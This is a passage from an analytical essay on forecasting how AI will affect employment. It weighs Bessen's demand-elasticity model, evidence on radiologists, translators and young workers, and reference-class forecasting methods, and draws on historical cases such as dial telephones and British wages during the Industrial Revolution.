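Three industries are a small sample, and all three are branches of manufacturing that had already risen and fallen when Bessen studied them. The sample therefore could not include a product whose market never filled up. However, Bessen proves that the elasticity crosses one for several common distributions of buyers' preferences, provided the price starts high enough and falls far enough. That makes an eventual turn likely in many industries, but it doesn't establish when the turn will come, and new uses for a product can postpone it.

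Bessen also fitted the model to the whole history, including the years when demand flattened. He reports that it accounts for at least 98 percent of the variation in consumption per person, but a cotton analyst in 1920 had no data from those later years and would have had to guess where the curve would level off, much as Modis did with internet use.

Trade is another complication. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, compares actual job losses with those his model predicts without imports. Rising productivity and weak growth in demand account for 71 percent of the textile jobs and 80 percent of the steel jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, but only 35 percent of the textile jobs lost since 1995. Most of the recent textile losses came from the collapse of American clothing manufacturing, which had bought the mills' cloth. Bessen ends his elasticity estimates for cotton in 1995 because his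 measure of consumption misses foreign cloth that arrives as finished clothes. His steel data have a similar problem after 1982.

The effect of automation is no easier to isolate in the car industry. Auto-parts makers in the Midwest cut more than 128,000 jobs between 2000 and 2006, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline to a recession, foreign competition and firms moving elsewhere in the country, as well as to automation.

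Bessen also tested the idea outside his three industries. If demand is closer to saturation in manufacturing than elsewhere, computers should have eliminated more jobs there. Between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 percent a year in manufacturing and gains of about 1 percent a year elsewhere. The gap between the two remained after he controlled for permanent differences between industries, but the gains outside manufacturing did not. The test therefore supports his claim that computers harm employment more in manufacturing, but gives weaker support to the hope that they create jobs in services.

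The assumption that matters most for AI is in q = A × L. Technology multiplies what a worker produces, so every yard of cloth still needs some labour. If a machine makes the cloth alone, nobody is employed to make it, however much demand grows. Bessen acknowledges this but defends the assumption with history. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance was largely due to automation. He limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years partly because AI might later replace people completely in many more occupations. In 2018 he wrote that AI failed miserably at many of the tasks people do. It can do far more of them now, so forecasters should not take the assumption for granted for the rest of that period.

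### Signs that a trend may turn

The most useful sign of saturation is how much customers spend. In the model, total spending on the product equals total wages (p × q = w × L), so the number of workers equals spending divided by the wage. The industry hires while spending grows faster than the wage. When price cuts start to reduce spending relative to the wage, the elasticity has dropped below one, even if the quantity sold is still rising. Real firms' revenue also covers materials, machines and profits, so an analyst should check that labour's share of spending isn't shrinking.

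A second warning sign is that machines have left few tasks to people. As with farm machinery, output must then rise much more to offset each further loss. If people's share of the work falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, output has to double to keep employment steady. Automating the last few tasks can therefore eliminate far more jobs than automating the first few did, and a long record of stable employment doesn't indicate whether this will happen.

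Customers may also find another way to get the same result, as bank customers did with their phones. Bessen's model assumes that a product has no close substitute that is improving quickly, so it can't predict this kind of turn, which can come fast. According to his notes on rival goods, American firms made 538,000 carriages, buggies and sulkies in 1914 and 34,000 in 1921. A forecaster would have needed to watch the price and quality of cars, because the carriage-makers' own productivity would not have revealed the danger.

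Hiring usually changes before the total number of jobs does. In an occupation where people stay for forty years, roughly one worker in forty is new each year. If employers cut hiring by a fifth and lay nobody off, the workforce shrinks by only half a percent in the first year. An analyst who waits for a noticeable fall in the total will learn about the change several years late.

### Radiologists

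In 2016, Hinton advised against training more radiologists because he expected AI to do the job better within five to ten years. The ten years ended in 2026. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, according to an economist who spoke to Fortune. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that their average salary was $571,000 in 2025.

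Hinton's warning failed as a forecast about jobs when judged by its own dates. He has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis. *Why do we still have so many radiologists?* (Smith, 2025) quotes his original comparison of a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. By that reasoning, employment could look healthy until the moment it fell, so healthy employment could refute the forecast only because Hinton had set a deadline.

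Critics claim more than the data support when they treat the question as settled. An American radiologist trains for about nine years after college, so a student who took Hinton's 2016 advice against training in radiology would have been missing from the profession only from about 2025. For most of the ten-year window, the number of radiologists reflects decisions that people made before he spoke. Pay is better evidence because it can respond to demand long before new doctors qualify, and high pay amid a reported shortage suggests that hospitals want more radiologists than they can find.

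None of the warning signs has appeared yet. Demand for scans is still growing, and many tasks remain. Gans, an economist who was present when Hinton made the forecast, argues that each imaging tool handles a narrow question and that someone has to know which question to ask. In Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI Will Reshape Radiology*, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz describes a future in which nearly all of the AI's decisions are correct and radiologists evaluate every one.

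Langlotz's scenario should worry radiologists more than it comforts them. Checking a machine that is almost always right is a small part of their old job, and hospitals have an obvious reason to question whether every scan needs it. Licensing and liability rules would slow any move to cut back on these checks. Alternatively, the treating doctor could read the scan with an AI system and call a radiologist only for difficult cases.

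CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government agency's projection that radiology employment will grow 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, against 3 percent for all occupations. The same agency expected slight growth for bank tellers in 2010. Data up to 2026 can show that image-reading software did not put most radiologists out of work within a decade, but not yet what happens once a system can read most kinds of scan without being told what to look for.

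### Translators

Machine translation was free and popular long before ChatGPT, so translators have had longer than most office workers to feel the effects. *Lost in Translation* (Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared American local labour markets between 2010 and 2023 and found that employment of translators grew more slowly where people took up Google Translate faster.

Frey and Llanos-Paredes's result concerns jobs that never appeared, so it is compatible with a rising number of translators. An optimist can end in 2023 and point to the headcount, while Frey and Llanos-Paredes end in the same year and compare the headcount with an estimate of what it would otherwise have been. The disagreement is about this counterfactual, so moving the end date would not settle it.

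The end date also limits what a study can show about the effect of newer language models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a study that stops in 2023 measures almost entirely the effect of older technology. Repeating the comparison with later years would show whether slower growth has become decline. The new comparison would still need to separate translators of routine documents from court and hospital interpreters, whose mistakes can do serious harm and whose clients may insist on a person.

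Translation looks closer to a fall in employment than radiology does. Cheaper translation surely increases the amount of text that people translate, but they can get much of the extra text straight from a machine, just as bank customers can now do their banking without visiting a branch. Translators still correct machine output and handle texts where style or legal precision matters, but demand for that work would have to grow a great deal to replace the rest.

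### Programmers and young workers

Some engineers now leave nearly all their coding to AI, so programming is a natural place to look for job losses. The best-known evidence, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), covers other occupations too. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same employers from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. It sorts occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to language models, and examines some separately, including software development and customer service.

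Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, hence the study's headline gap of 19 percent. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that young people lost 19 percent of their jobs in the exposed ones.

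The optimists' main figure comes from the same data. Among workers of all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 4 percent, against 6 percent overall. Optimists and pessimists can use the same start and end dates and disagree only because one group looks at all workers and the other at people in their early twenties. The earlier point about hiring is a reason to watch the young, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have mainly recruited fewer of them, without letting more go.

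The gap is larger with a later end date, rising from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026 on the same measure. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13 and then 16 percent, but these came from a different method, which adjusts for changes at individual firms. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites the 16 percent figure. Comparing 13 percent with 19 percent would suggest that the gap widened by six points, but it widened by four on the same measure.

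November 2022 is a natural start date for a study of generative AI, but AI's effect on the labour market is hard to isolate from that date because technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates were rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and less exposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, but argue that by November 2022 the exposed group was back at roughly its pre-pandemic position, so the later fall was more than a correction. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

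Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, move the start date back by decades. They measure how much worse young workers did in exposed industries than in others, then subtract the same difference for older workers. Government employment records up to the end of 2025 show a relative fall of about 16 percent. When they apply the same classification of industries to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, they find falls of between 15 and 18 percent, before generative AI existed.

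That result shows that young people in these industries are vulnerable to many kinds of shock, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the recent fall. In the earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs as well, while this time their employment seems to have held up. The recent fall is also larger than those Meng and Chen usually find outside recessions. Their other source, a household survey that runs to September 2026, gives less clear results. The relative fall is about 12 percent when they compare national totals, but only 2 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they give each combination of state, occupation and month equal weight.

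Studies that observe which firms adopt AI could in principle settle the matter, but so far they conflict. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* describes American research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, and Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who concluded that adoption was not the main reason for the decline in early-career jobs. Even a perfect study of adopters would miss young people a firm turned away because it expected to need fewer of them later.

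The young-worker gap is weaker evidence about programmers than people often assume. The gap remains when computer occupations are excluded, so software jobs alone can't explain it. Meng and Chen also cite research linking the adoption of Copilot, an AI coding assistant, with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Bessen's model predicts this result if cheaper software attracts many new buyers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending on the elasticity of demand.

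The record is too short to show where that elasticity is heading. Companies may want a lot of software they can't afford, in which case programming today resembles cotton in 1810. But AI is also reducing the share of the work left to programmers, and a customer who can get a working program by describing it to an AI system may not hire a programmer. Spending on programmers' services relative to their pay would be a better guide than the amount of code produced. Payroll records also pick up new firms and new kinds of job only after a delay.

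The age groups offer a test over the next few years. By June 2026 the gap was largely confined to workers under 26. Most people now aged 26 to 30 were old enough to start their careers before AI could do much of the work, but from about 2027 more of the workers who came after them will enter that age group. If those workers have found jobs in exposed occupations by then, employers will only have delayed their start. If the gap instead spreads to that age group, the loss of entry-level jobs will have begun to reduce the supply of experienced workers, and the totals that optimists cite today will be less likely to stay stable.

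## Choosing a reference class

Data on how AI affects employment cover only a few years, so forecasters rely on older technologies and must choose which ones to count. Machines that took over part of a job suggest a milder future than machines that took over all of it, and AI resembles both groups in some respects. The choice of group can therefore determine the forecast, even without a close look at AI.

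### One event, many base rates

Every event belongs to many groups, and an outcome that is common in one group may be rare in another. The forecaster David Manheim illustrates this in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) with the question of whether Kim Jong Un will stay alive. North Korean men can expect to live to 68. Kim's father reached 70 and his grandfather 82. Other dictators might be a better guide, especially dictators of small nuclear powers who know that rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme. But a closer comparison leaves fewer cases to count, and Kim is the only member of this last group.

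A forecaster can't escape this reference class problem by adopting another definition of probability. If a probability is a frequency, it depends on the group. A classical probability is calculated by counting equally possible outcomes, so it depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. A logical probability is a measure of how strongly the evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which evidence someone includes and how they describe it. A propensity is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, so someone has to decide when two set-ups count as the same.

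Subjectivists treat probability as a person's degree of belief. Those who allow any consistent set of beliefs don't need to choose a reference class, but they must then accept 5 percent and 95 percent as equally good estimates of the chance that AI will shrink an occupation. Those who also require beliefs to match known frequencies still have to choose which frequencies to use.

It helps to treat every probability as conditional. The chance of job losses if a machine does part of a job can differ from the chance if it does the whole job, and both can be correct. The forecaster still has to decide which condition to rely on.

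The problem is less serious for people who make thousands of similar forecasts. Suppose two hospital models seem equally accurate overall, but for the same 1,000 patients one predicts a 10 percent chance of readmission and the other 30 percent. The hospital can count how many are readmitted. If 280 are, the first model was wrong about that group, and correcting it makes it more accurate. The hospital can then repeat this with another large group on which the models disagree. Each correction reduces a model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. By then the models nearly agree about almost every patient, although the hospital still doesn't know any single patient's true risk.

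AI's long-run effect on work is a single case, because nobody can introduce AI into a thousand economies and count the results. Parts of that effect can be observed many times, since AI is entering hundreds of occupations, and employment data can disprove a forecast of which ones will shrink first. But those occupations are far from independent trials, because they share one technology and one economy.

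### How forecasters use a class

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea of the outside view with Amos Tversky in the 1970s, once helped a small team design a school curriculum in Israel, as Green and Armstrong (2004) recount in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. He asked each member how long they would need to prepare a proposal, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the member with the most experience of such work to think of similar teams. That member said about 40 percent had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years, and the team's own project ended up taking eight.

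The man knew all this when he made his own, much shorter estimate. *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes such mistakes to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect statistics on past cases.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new project.
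2. Find the distribution of their outcomes, such as how far each went over budget.
3. Compare the new project with the others to decide where in that distribution it probably falls.

For AI and jobs, the second step would produce a range of employment changes that followed the arrival of past machines. A single average would not show whether every occupation in the class shrank a little or most were unharmed and a few disappeared.

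Simple statistics can describe the trade-off in the first step. When a forecaster estimates a frequency p from n independent cases, the typical error due to chance is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If the true rate p is one half, an estimate from four cases has a typical error of 25 percentage points, and an estimate from a hundred cases has a typical error of 5. Suppose the four cases are machines very like AI, while the hundred are a mixed group whose true rate differs from AI's by b points. The typical error from using the mixed group is √(b² + 5²), which stays below 25 until b reaches about 24. So a loose comparison with many cases can be more accurate than a close comparison with few. But a gap of more than 24 points is easy to imagine for a technology that may be able to do whole jobs, and the forecaster can't tell from the data how large b is.

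With enough data, forecasters can choose the reference class that has produced the most accurate forecasts in the past. In *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth*, Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021) looked for the company features that best identify a useful class and found past operating margins particularly helpful. Historians of technology have far fewer cases, but they could still run a small version of this test by hiding one machine's outcome, forecasting it from the other machines in each candidate class, and checking which class comes closest.

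### How well the method works

People often stop at the first comparison that seems to fit. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after looking only at the British port of Milford Haven, which officials considered the most comparable site. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to prove that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

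Green and Armstrong tested a more disciplined approach. They sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. The experts were asked which of three to six possible outcomes had followed. Some used only their judgment. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each for similarity from 0 to 10, and matched each one's outcome to one of the options. Green and Armstrong then took the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as the forecast.

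| Basis of the forecast | Correct | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 28% | n/a |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% | 106 |
| Experts' own forecast after listing analogies | 42% | 94 |
| Outcome of the closest analogy | 46% | 97 |
| The same, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Forecasts based on the closest analogy were more accurate than unaided judgment in seven of the eight conflicts. Some of that advantage may come from who took part, because Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and fewer people were willing to do the longer task. The 60 percent figure is especially hard to interpret because people who know several similar conflicts, one of them at first hand, might forecast well by any method.

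In 22 cases, experts listed analogies and then made a forecast that contradicted them. Those forecasts were right 25 percent of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. The sample is small, but the result should worry anyone who lists past technologies and then explains why AI will be different.

Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of pooling all 210 analogies, and these were right only 39 or 40 percent of the time. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) had more success with large classes. In their study of private-equity investments, a reference class of analogies performed better than a few familiar to the investor. McKinsey's *Taking the “outside view”* describes an exercise in which a private-equity group expected a return of about 50 percent on a current investment. The group then filled in a table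 of comparable investments and found that its estimate was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The exercise showed that the group's estimate conflicted with its own comparisons, but it didn't show which figure was right.

Lovallo and colleagues' second study forecast film revenues. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, a podcast interview, Lovallo says the class consisted of 40 films chosen by genre, actors and story line. Participants saw little more than a poster and a line or two of description, and rated how similar the films were to the one being forecast. Adding these ratings to a standard statistical model based on facts such as the budget reduced the average error to 25 percent.

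Lovallo contrasts this with a studio head who put his own average error at 100 percent. But the studio head's example was a film he expects to make $100 million that instead makes $50 million or $150 million, which is an error of 50 percent of the forecast. The published finding that similarity ratings beat regression models is better evidence than the anecdote.

Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, explain that this method combines people's similarity ratings by simple statistical procedures. One such procedure is a weighted average:

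forecast = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

A forecast can average the outcomes of past cases, weighting each by its rated similarity to AI. In a hypothetical example, employment in the affected occupation changed by +20, +10, −10 and −60 percent after the introduction of four different machines, respectively. The plain average is −10 percent. If raters score the machines' similarity to AI at 2, 5, 5 and 8, the weighted average is −22 percent. Someone who recalled only the most similar case would forecast −60 percent. Lowering the last rating from 8 to 2 changes the weighted forecast to −6 percent.

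The ratings therefore matter a great deal, and unbiased ones are harder to get for AI than for films. Lovallo's participants had no stake in the answer. Anyone who rates how closely an office worker resembles a horse already knows that machines replaced horses, and that knowledge could bias the rating.

Pooling may have worked better for films because revenue is a number, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, whereas a conflict has to end in one of a few ways. The film forecasters also had dozens of comparable cases, while the conflict experts supplied about two each. The gap of six or seven points on roughly a hundred forecasts could also be luck. Employment change is a number too, which favours pooling, but there are few well-documented machines to compare, so forecasting it is closer to the conflict experts' situation than to the film forecasters'.

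### The dispute over the outside view

None of these experiments involved a technology as unusual as AI, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long denied that such results apply to it. In the mailing-list exchange *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that no past situation was similar enough, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the result should be. The economist Robin Hanson (2005) replied that useful comparisons don't require nearly identical cases. He also proposed classing Yudkowsky's position with earlier predictions of events that supposedly resembled nothing before them.

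Yudkowsky developed his objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepts that the outside view works for routine tasks. For example, Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, which is when they had said they usually finished. With a record like that, a forecaster can ask when a student finished previous essays and ignore the student's reasons for optimism.

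Self-improving AI has no such record, and people have put it in very different classes. One critic grouped it with prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson compared it to farming and industry, which had each sped up growth. Yudkowsky could have compared it to the origin of life. Whatever happens, someone will be able to claim afterwards that their class was right. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis", and objects most to people who pick a class and then treat further argument as a sign of bias.

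He says the outside view should be used only when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. A system that writes software, reads scans and answers customers differs from cash machines, ticket machines and self-service checkouts more than those machines differ from each other, so a forecast for AI based on them is only an analogy.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the conversation and had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He sees the difference between inside and outside views as one of degree. Outside views rely on features that are easy to observe and have proved useful before, while inside views rely on less familiar concepts and longer chains of inference.

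Hanson's account seems closer to the truth. Yudkowsky's condition, strictly applied, would rule out using the historical record to forecast almost anything new. Reasoning about causes can also fail. Hinton reasoned from what image-recognition software could do, but when his deadline passed, more radiologists were working than before. A forecaster who had looked at machines that took over only some of an occupation's tasks would probably have done better over those ten years.

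Anyone who starts from a base rate also has to say how far the differences between AI and past machines should shift the odds. In the invented example of twelve machines, employment fell in three cases, so the odds of a decline start at 1 to 3. To reach a 90 percent chance of decline, or odds of 9 to 1, a pessimist needs evidence about AI strong enough to multiply the starting odds by 27. With the four extra machines, the odds start at 7 to 9, and the evidence has to multiply them by only about 12. In both cases the pessimist has to defend the size of the adjustment, as does an optimist who adjusts the odds downward.

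Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objects to the term "outside view." In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he says people use it for extending trends, deferring to surveys, correcting for bias by intuition and dismissing ideas because they sound strange. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class, yet the other methods benefit from the good reputation of the experiments. Cotra's model of AI timelines is on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of inside views. He would keep the methods but call each by its own name, reserving "analogy" for comparisons with few cases or weaker similarities.

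A critical reviewer of the post replied that people also misuse the word "truth." Another commenter, who liked the post, still found it useful to distinguish looking for patterns from looking for mechanisms. Lovallo regrets the name he and Kahneman chose, because executives think it means asking an outsider. For arguments about jobs, it may be enough to ask which reference class the speaker means and how many cases are in it, since someone who can't answer is not forecasting from one.

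Manheim recommends consulting several reference classes when more than one seems to fit. Kahneman gave the same advice in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). He said that if the classes agree, the forecast is probably more or less right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more. Agreement is reassuring only if the classes contain different cases. The case of the working horse belongs in the classes of engines, general-purpose technologies, and machines that completely replaced their predecessors, but counting it three times adds no evidence.

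When classes disagree, the forecaster can ask what the disagreement depends on. Manheim doubts that choosing better weights will solve the problem, and thinks that forecasters need some understanding of causes to use a class well. Suppose employment fell in 25 percent of cases where a machine took over part of a job and in 80 percent of cases where it took over all of it. If q is the probability that AI will take over all of a particular job, the chance of decline is

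0.80q + 0.25(1 − q)

That is about 42 percent if q is 30 percent, and about 64 percent if q is 70 percent. People who were arguing about cash machines and horses can instead argue about q, which depends on what AI systems can do and how firms use them.

### Five tests for a proposed class

These questions apply to the AI systems that a forecaster expects during the whole forecast period, as well as to today's.

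1. Does the machine do part of the work or all of it? Bessen's count of one occupation in 271 gives a base rate of 0.4 percent for complete replacement by automation. That is a reasonable starting point for a machine that leaves people some tasks, but a poor one for a machine that could do them all. The forecaster should also check whether customers can bypass the occupation, as bank customers did with their phones.

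2. Can the machine also do the new tasks that arise? Looms created work for mechanics because a loom couldn't repair another loom. AI creates work too, such as checking its output, but a later system may be able to do the checking. Researchers could measure how long each new task remains mostly human work. If no machine in the class could take over new tasks, the class has no base rate for machines that can, which is different from a base rate of zero.

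3. How fast do the machine's cost and supply change? If workers' ages are evenly spread over forty-year careers, an occupation that stops hiring shrinks by a quarter in a decade without layoffs. By Oks's figures, the number of American cash machines per person grew by about 15 percent a year between 1975 and 2000, as banks bought and installed them one by one. A software company can offer a new model to all its customers on the same day, although computing capacity limits how much they can use it. A class of slow-spreading machines could give the right final level of employment and still badly underestimate the disruption along the way.

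4. Can the people it displaces move to other work? Farm workers could learn factory jobs, but horses had nowhere to go. The number of jobs in one occupation can't answer this question, so the forecaster needs records that follow workers after they leave, including what they earn next. Most past machines affected a few occupations at a time while others kept hiring. If AI reduces the demand for bookkeepers, translators and customer-service staff together, they will compete for the same remaining jobs, and the earlier record will make moving look too easy.

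5. Did the author choose the cases without regard to their outcome? A list of false alarms about technology will always show that the alarms were false. McKinsey's favourite example has a similar weakness. The music company EMI lost money on the first CT scanners, and Lovallo argues that a class of newcomers to medical devices would have revealed its poor chances, but he picked EMI knowing that it had failed. His advice to companies is sounder: everyone should agree on the cases before seeing the result. It is too late to hide what happened to tellers and horses, but an author can write down a rule for inclusion and apply it to a complete list, such as every occupation in a census.

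The wording of the question can also bias the choice of cases. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to what they called "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), called the execution "disturbingly flawed". Whatever his reasons, the word "alarm" is likely to make experts think of alarms that came to nothing. Asking for precedents for "the AI panic" will likewise bring to mind different cases than asking for machines that learned to do most of a job.

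## Comparing AI with labour-saving machines

Labour-saving machinery, from the power loom to the industrial robot, is probably the most familiar reference class for AI. The usual argument is that such machines have always destroyed jobs, but new work has always replaced the lost jobs, and AI will follow the same pattern. Zeytoon-Nejad, for instance, describes AI as the latest wave of "creative destruction", in which new products and firms displace old ones. But he also calls it "synthetic labor", because it substitutes for mental work, whereas earlier machines mostly replaced physical effort.

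The usual argument is about the total number of jobs, so it can be right even if many people who lose the old jobs never get one of the new ones, as happened when American telephone companies replaced their operators.

### Telephone operators

In 1920 most American callers still had to ask an operator, who connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators, many of them for AT&T, the dominant telephone company and soon the country's largest employer. Dial telephones then let customers connect their own local calls. By 1940, 60 percent of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials.

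Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could measure the effect unusually well because cities switched to dial telephone service at different dates. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross found the dates in company archives and local newspapers, then compared changes in women's employment between cities that had switched and cities of similar size that had not. Their main sample has 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. In those cities, the number of young telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost at once.

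Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 women already working as operators from one census to the next, ten years later. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so they used family trees on a public genealogy website to match the records. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. The switch to dial made operators 8 percentage points less likely to be in the same job a decade later, and made those over 25 about 7 points less likely to be working. Among those who kept working, the switch moved roughly one in ten into a lower-paying occupation.

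A 1933 government survey by Ethel Best covered 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities. A year later the telephone company had rehired 18 of them and other employers had hired 33, often after a period of unemployment and at lower pay.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The share of women aged 16 to 25 with a job rose by only 0.03 percentage points, even though the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Women under 21 were more likely to take restaurant jobs, which paid less.

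The finding that later cohorts kept their employment rate is somewhat uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 0.03 runs from about −0.8 to +0.9, so this estimate alone can't quite rule out a loss as large as the missing operator jobs. Such a loss is unlikely, though, because growth in secretarial and restaurant work offset most of the fall in operator jobs. The evidence on pay is weaker. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear drop in young women's wages, but their data could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

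Dial telephones did little to create the replacement jobs directly. Telephone companies typically raised their rates when they switched to dialling, which saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year and so hardly made other firms richer. Most of the additional secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some lawyers and doctors may have wanted stenographers all along but couldn't compete with the telephone company for them. In the cities where the early Depression was most severe, however, young women's employment fell after the switch.

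National totals hide nearly all of this, as the census counts show.

| Thousands of people | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73 | 135 | 182 | 153 |
| Young, white, American-born women among them | 52 | 92 | 108 | 42 |
| Operators at other employers | 2 | 6 | 23 | 41 |

An optimist could point out that the telephone industry had 13 percent more operators in 1940 than in 1920, after two decades of automation. But from 1930 to 1940, the number fell by 16 percent. Including switchboard operators at hotels, hospitals and other firms raises the increase since 1920 to 38 percent, yet the number of young women working as operators in the telephone industry fell by more than half over the same two decades. Demand for calls was growing so fast that only a comparison between cities could show how dial telephones had affected operator jobs.

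This case supports the usual argument better than the case of bank tellers does, because it has a credible counterfactual. But dial telephones removed only about 2 percent of young women's jobs, and the switching equipment could only connect calls. Turnover was also as high as 40 percent a year, so many of the young women who missed out on these jobs would have held them only briefly. The important question for young people whom employers now turn away from jobs exposed to AI is what other work they find.

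### British wages in the Industrial Revolution

Employment can hold up while pay stagnates. The best-known example is Britain during the Industrial Revolution. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares British output per worker in that period with the real wage, which is pay adjusted for the cost of living. Allen named the period of stagnant pay after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s.

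| Years | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |
| 1780–1900 | +177% | +150% |

The bottom row combines the other two. Wages nearly kept up with output over the whole period, but by 1840 they had fallen far behind. Someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 by then, so the later gains came too late for that generation. An IMF article (2025) retells this history and adds that information technology has raised productivity much faster than steam did in its early decades.

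Allen argues that the pause in wage growth and the recovery had the same cause. New technology raised the demand for mills and machines, which raised profits. Owners invested part of those profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise with productivity. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. If they are right, the pause is much weaker evidence about the effects of machines. Allen suspects that these events were incidental, because his model reproduces both the pause and the recovery without them. That supports his explanation, but expensive food could still have mattered.

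The wage figures are also in dispute. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from a pro-technology think tank, calls the story of stagnant wages contested at best and possibly wrong. The 12 percent rise comes from the historian Charles Feinstein, and Allen's own price index raises it to 18 percent. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, cites two higher estimates for the same years, 35 percent from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf and 46.5 percent from Gregory Clark. He also revises the growth of output per worker down to 38 percent. Depending on the series, wages fell well behind output per worker, roughly kept pace with it, or grew faster.

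Allen and Crafts both prefer the lower wage figures. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *Unreal Wages?*, use the pay of men on annual contracts, because estimates based on daily wages require a guess about how many days people worked. They argue that other historians have assumed too few working days for the Industrial Revolution. Some of the extra income in Humphries and Weisdorf's series may therefore come from more days of work rather than higher daily pay. Historians are still re-estimating these wages. Paker, Stephenson and Wallis (2025), in *Predictive Modeling the Past*, use machine learning to fill gaps in English wage records from 1200 to 1900.

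Crafts's main objection concerns prices. Historians measure living standards by adjusting wages for the price of what workers buy, such as food. But measuring how income is divided between workers and owners requires adjusting wages for the price of what the economy produces, including cotton cloth, which was getting much cheaper. Adjusted this way, pay rose by 44 percent between 1780 and 1840, slightly more than output per worker. Starting the comparison in 1770 reverses the result, with pay rising by 40 percent and output per worker by 44 percent.

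Labour's share of national income rose from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860 on Crafts's figures, but fell to 44 percent on Allen's. Crafts's figures are compatible with disappointing living standards, because workers' share of income can hold steady while the things they buy become more expensive relative to the things they make.

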